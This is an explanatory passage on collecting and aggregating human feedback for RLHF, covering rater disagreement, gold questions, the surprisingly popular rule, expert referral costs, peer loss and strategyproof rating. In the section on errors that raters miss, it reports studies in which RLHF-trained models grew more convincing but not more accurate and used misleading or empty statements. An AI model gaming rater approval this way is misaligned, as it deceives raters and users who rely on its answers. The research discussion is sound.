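Even when a model can answer correctly, a label-free method may detect something other than correctness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that look for consistent patterns in a model's answers or internal activity. They took pairs of mathematics solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. This reduced most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Adding extra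 punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than five points, probably because punctuation is less salient to the model.

In another test, the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly every method sorted them by political leaning, a shared cue within a single model. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgments, which have no correct answer, as about mathematics. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, since an organiser who uses these methods for lack of correct labels has nothing to check the results against.

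## How could these methods be used in collecting human feedback on AI?

Developers still pay people to judge language models' answers, because software cannot check most of them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a model's answers. The developer trains a reward model to predict the raters' choices, then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If many raters wrongly prefer the same kind of answer, the language model learns to give it.

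Most of the methods described so far need several raters per item, but RLHF data often have only one. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a data set with four judgments per comparison, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. It then picked one of the four at random to imitate typical RLHF data.

Projects that collect more judgments usually collect only three to five. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) paid three Mechanical Turk workers a cent each per comparison and took the majority vote. For *Reward Lightning* (2026), five professional annotators rated each video. Gold questions made up 5% of the pairs, and the researchers discarded all data from anyone who failed them.

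*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate procedure, which the chipmaker Nvidia used for more than 40,000 comparisons. Three to five raters compare each pair of responses on a six-point scale, from −3 if the first is much better to +3 if the second is. Nvidia averages the three ratings that agree most, but drops the comparison if even those differ by more than two points.

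This removes careless ratings, but it can also remove those of an informed minority. Suppose two of five raters notice a factual error in the second response and answer −2, while the others miss it and answer +2, +2 and +1. The procedure discards the two informed ratings and records the second response as better. Applying the surprisingly popular rule afterwards would not help, because the dissenting votes have already been removed.

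Keeping only the three most similar of five ratings also inflates agreement. If raters had only two options, at least three of the five would always match, so the ratings kept would be unanimous even if everyone had answered at random. Wang and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and attribute it partly to this filtering.

### How often do raters agree?

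How often raters agree depends mostly on the question. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time. Three raters who checked professional work against pass-or-fail criteria for *MKA* (2026) agreed 99.8% of the time. Experts who chose the better of two pieces of work for *GDPval* (2025) agreed 71% of the time. For early RLHF projects, *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites rates of 76% at OpenAI and 63% at Anthropic.

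Some of this disagreement arises because individual raters change their answers. In a small test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. This fell to 59% when they had first called that response only slightly better.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show which verdict was right, since consistent raters can still be wrong.

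### Errors that raters miss

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and others reported that RLHF had made a model better at convincing people that its answers were correct, but no better at the task. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly found that after RLHF, far more of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating (over 80%), but the model also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

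*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered hard two-option questions about science, logic and probability, on which people in an earlier test had averaged 47% correct. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer.

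When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the model that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 48%. Raters usually aren't told the correct label either. But they often just read an answer instead of conversing with the model, and Jones and colleagues found that conversations were much more persuasive than a fixed hint.

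Experts miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of these errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They often noticed an error without acting on it. They revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right.

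A majority can even be wrong every time. For *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read transcripts and judged whether an AI system had really followed its instructions. It had in 15 cases, but the majority vote was not correct in any of them. The task was deliberately hard, and the transcripts may not have shown what the system did. If so, no rater was informed, and no way of combining their votes would have helped.

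### Experts and crowdworkers

Experts sometimes see things that crowdworkers don't. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) looked at responses that experts considered dismissive. In 48% of those conversations, at least one crowdworker thought the response validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agreed with the researchers' own coding of political texts more often than 165 crowdworkers did.

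Organisers can't find experts just by asking people whether they are experts. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people had to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who said they were experts in English got 68.5% right and those who didn't got 69.0%, while local students with relevant training got 80.8%. Gold questions, whose answers are already known, would have been a better way to identify the experts.

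*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that experts' disagreement on subjective questions is part of what researchers should study, not an error to remove.

### When is there a correct label?

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why a developer might follow raters' judgments. Raters can extend the designers' judgment to cases they have no time to consider themselves. Raters can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority to decide, as representatives of the public. The table shows what each reason implies, using Coyne's examples.

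| Role of the raters | Example | What the label should match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | What the designers would have said |
| Evidence about a fact | Did the model give the right medication dosage? | The fact |
| Evidence about a community | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | The range of views in the community |
| Authority | Should the model take a stance on a controversial political question? | The decision of a representative group |

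Only the second row clearly describes the problem that the surprisingly popular rule solves. The first row has a correct label in a sense, but the designers can supply it themselves. OpenAI took this approach in an early RLHF project, where it preferred raters who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time.

In the third row, the rule could do harm. Suppose 30% of people find a response offensive, but people predict on average that only 20% will. "Offensive" is then surprisingly popular, so the rule would choose it even though 70% disagree. The developer wants to know the 30% itself. Liu, Wang and colleagues likewise treat each preference label as a random draw from the population's views, so the quantity to recover is a percentage.

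In the fourth row, overruling the majority because people misjudged the size of the minority would defeat the purpose of asking representatives. Screening the representatives for agreement would also defeat it, because the group would become less representative.

Payments for truthful reports can still be useful for matters of taste, where people's real opinions are worth knowing whether or not they are correct. The Bayesian truth serum rewards people for reporting those opinions.

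Many judgments mix these roles. A rater who calls a response more helpful may mean that it is accurate or that it is pleasant to read. Coyne recommends asking about each aspect separately and handling the answers differently. When the type of question is unclear, Chew and colleagues offer a statistical check of whether the labels fit one truth shared by all raters or a separate truth for each. But a strong shared cue might look like a shared truth, since it also makes raters agree.

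### Twenty raters and an expert

For factual items, an organiser could combine several of these methods. The protocol below is inferred from separate results, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole. Suppose 20 people judge whether a chatbot gave the right dosage of a common painkiller.

1. The organiser hides one gold question among every ten ordinary items, includes some on which the likely cue is misleading, and drops raters who do badly.
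2. Each rater says whether the chatbot's answer is correct.
3. Each rater predicts how many out of 100 other raters would call it correct.
4. If the majority label is also the surprisingly popular one, the organiser accepts it. If not, an expert decides.

The third step relies on people using their own answer as evidence about others' answers. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) describes this tendency as a well-established finding in psychology.

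Suppose 13 of 20 raters call the dosage correct and predict, on average, that 85% of raters will agree with them. The other seven call it incorrect and predict that 75% will call it correct. The average prediction across all 20 is that 81.5% will call it correct, but 65% actually do. "Incorrect" is therefore surprisingly popular, so the item goes to an expert.

The organiser shouldn't simply overrule the majority, because with 20 votes the vote share has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a gap of 16.5 points could be due to chance. With three raters, the standard error would be about 28 points.

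The protocol also misses errors when the informed raters don't expect others to be misled. The two rules can then produce the same wrong label, so the expert never sees the item.

### What would it cost?

The Mechanical Turk workers above got one cent per comparison, while *PADMÉ* (2026) paid software engineers and researchers 50 dollars to rate 75 pairs, or about 67 cents per pair. For a rough estimate, we can assume that an ordinary rater's answer costs 20 cents, a prediction 5 cents and an expert's judgment 5 dollars.

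Twenty answers then cost $4.00 and twenty predictions cost $1.00. Gold questions add 10% of that $5.00, or $0.50. If the two rules disagree on 10% of items, the expert adds an average of $0.50 per item. The total is $6.00 per item, 50% more than a plain vote of 20 people.

To estimate accuracy, we can assume that the majority is wrong on 15% of items and that the surprisingly popular rule makes 21% fewer errors, as it did across Prelec and colleagues' 490 items. If the two rules disagree on 100 of every 1,000 items, the majority is wrong on about 66 of those 100 and right on about 34. We also assume that experts are right 95% of the time and err independently.

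| Method | Cost per item | Estimated accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of 20 raters | $4.00 | 85% |
| Protocol with referral | $6.00 | 91% |
| One expert | $5.00 | 95% |
| Majority of three experts | $15.00 | 99% |

On these assumptions, the organiser should hire one expert from the start, because that is cheaper and more accurate. The estimate leaves out any benefit from dropping raters who fail the gold questions, but it probably overstates how well the rule would work, because Prelec and colleagues' questions suited it.

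The protocol is cheaper than using one expert if an expert judgment costs more than about $6. If an expert judgment costs $20, the protocol costs $7.50 per item. Experts can cost far more than that, since each comparison for *GDPval* took an expert more than an hour on average. But if an expert needs an hour, a crowdworker who spends a minute on the same item is unlikely to know the answer, and the protocol works only if at least some raters know it.

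Training can also be expensive. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) reports that new annotators typically needed one and a half to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy, which was the project's largest cost. The protocol makes most sense where experts are too scarce to review every item but some ordinary raters know the answer.

An organiser could test this on 1,000 items. The two rules would give different answers on about 100 of them, and a 66 to 34 split in favour of the surprisingly popular rule would be unlikely to arise by chance. Asking three experts about those items, and about 100 others to see how many errors the protocol misses, would bring the total cost to about $8,500. With only 200 items, the expected split would be about 13 to 7, which could easily arise by chance.

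### Which parts have projects tried?

*Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) came close to the third step. People labelled small photographs with probabilities and were asked to consider how 100 other crowdworkers might respond, which was meant to make the probabilities more representative. But the surprisingly popular rule needs each rater's own answer and their prediction of others' answers separately, so that the organiser can compare the two.

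Predictions may also be harder to collect than votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that feedback should be natural to give, informative and usable for training. Predictions can be informative, but online workers' predictions about Prelec and colleagues' trivia mostly averaged near 50%, so people may not find them natural. Organisers could instead use correlations between raters' past answers, as Ai and colleagues did with language models. They note that collecting enough answers is cheap with models, whereas human raters would have to label many of the same items.

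Liu, Cai and colleagues tried gold questions with a bonus on comparisons of chatbot responses, in the experiment with 90 people described earlier.

Referral is more developed, though with language models as the first judges. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) start with a cheap model and pass an item to a stronger one if the first isn't confident enough. To measure confidence, they show the model examples of several people's past judgments, ask it to judge as each person would, and check how much these judgments agree. They set the confidence thresholds using a few hundred items with human labels. If even the strongest model isn't confident enough, the item gets no label.

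On one set of chatbot conversations, this method agreed with people more than 80% of the time while labelling 79% of the items, and the cheaper models labelled 88% of those. But the guarantee is for agreement with the majority of human raters, so if a cue misleads most raters, a model that confidently makes the same mistake counts as correct.

The social network X uses another alternative to majority voting in Community Notes, which lets users add corrective notes to posts and rate each other's notes. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, explains that the system models each rating as the sum of how generous the rater is, how good the note is, and how well the note's political slant matches the rater's. The system publishes notes with high estimated quality, which usually requires support from people who otherwise disagree.

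Political slant works like a shared cue, and the system can correct for it because it pushes different raters' ratings in opposite directions. If all raters preferred longer notes, the system would treat length as a sign of quality.

### Peer loss

An organiser with only one label per item can't compare raters on the same item, but can still use peer prediction to train a classifier, such as a model that flags harmful outputs. *Peer Loss Functions* (Liu and Guo, 2020) treats the classifier as one rater and the human label as its peer, then applies the rule that rewards agreement on the same item and subtracts agreement across different items.

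Training normally minimises a loss $L$, a number that is higher the further the classifier's prediction is from the label. If $c_i$ is the classifier's prediction for item *i* and $r_i$ the rater's possibly wrong label, the peer loss is

$$L(c_i,r_i)-L(c_j,r_k),$$

where *j* and *k* are two other items drawn at random. The second term compares the prediction for one item with the label of another, so a classifier gains nothing by always giving the most common label.

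Suppose half of all outputs are harmful, and raters miss 60% of the harmful ones and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. They then flag 25% of all outputs, so a classifier that labels everything harmless would mismatch 25% of their labels. A perfect classifier would mismatch 35%, so ordinary training would favor the classifier that never detects harm.

| Classifier | Disagreement on the same item | Disagreement on different items | Peer loss |
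| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 35% | 50% | −0.15 |
| Always "harmless" | 25% | 25% | 0 |

The perfect classifier has the lower peer loss, so training would favour it, even though most raters get every harmful output wrong.

This works because label errors shrink all peer losses by the same factor. If $e_+$ is the share of harmful outputs that raters miss and $e_-$ the share of harmless ones that they flag, Liu and Guo prove that

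$$\text{expected peer loss with raters' labels}=(1-e_+-e_-)\times\text{expected peer loss with correct labels}.$$

The factor here is 1 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the perfect classifier's peer loss with correct labels would be −0.5. The organiser doesn't need to know either error rate. But the method depends on three assumptions:

- The two error rates add up to less than 1, so that the labels are better than chance. Otherwise training would favour the reversed labels.
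- Errors depend only on the correct label and not on anything else about the item.
- Both labels are equally common. If they aren't, the classifier's error rate can exceed the best possible by up to the difference between their shares. With 5% harmful outputs, that is 90 percentage points, so the guarantee is worth little. Liu and Guo correct this by giving the second term a different weight, but the right weight depends on the error rates.

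The second assumption fails when raters rely on the same cue. If they always prefer the longer answer, and length is unrelated to correctness, a classifier that picks the longer answer has a peer loss of −0.5, while one that picks the correct answer has a peer loss of 0. Training minimises peer loss, so it would teach the classifier to pick the longer answer.

Liu and Guo's experiments don't test this, because they flipped labels at random. Peer loss was among the best methods on most data sets, but not all. When 40% of labels were flipped, it reached 82% accuracy on one data set, compared with 63% for ordinary training, and 74% on another, where the best alternative reached 79%.

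Peer loss would probably help less when raters compare two responses. A developer can shuffle the order of the responses so that "first" and "second" are correct equally often. Shuffling also makes raters wrongly choose "first" about as often as they wrongly choose "second", and ordinary training already works fairly well despite such balanced errors.

### Raters who want to steer the model

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that raters may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. Paying for honesty may not work on someone who cares more about how the model behaves than about the payment.

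*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want the trained model to suit their own preferences. Each rater values certain features of a response, and the developer wants the model that raters like best on average. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others do.

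They prove that existing methods are not strategyproof and that a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, one rater disagrees with everyone else and gains a large influence on the model by pretending to care strongly about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

With *k* raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best achievable average benefit, or 5% with 20 raters. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either let one fixed voter decide or choose between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can produce a terrible result for most people.

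Under further assumptions, a median can avoid most of this loss. Suppose five raters want a model's level of caution to be 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9. The average is 4.6, and the last rater can raise it to 6.8 by claiming to want 20. The median is 4 in both cases. That rater could change the median only by reporting a number below 4, which would move it further from 9.

Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each rater's preferences separately, take the median across raters for each feature, and choose the model that does best under cautious estimates. If each rater makes enough varied comparisons, a rater gains almost nothing by lying. If there are also many raters, the chosen model is close to the best one. But they assume that the developer can adjust each feature independently. Stanford's chapter notes that a very helpful response may unavoidably carry some risk, and if so, helpfulness and safety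 are not independent.

On a factual question with two possible answers, a median gives the majority's label. The protocol with 20 raters limits the damage in another way, since dishonest predictions can affect the label only by changing whether an expert sees the item. In the dosage example, if four of the 13 raters who called the answer correct had predicted that nobody else would, the average prediction would have fallen from 81.5% to 64.5%, just below the actual 65%. The organiser would then have accepted the majority's label without asking an expert.
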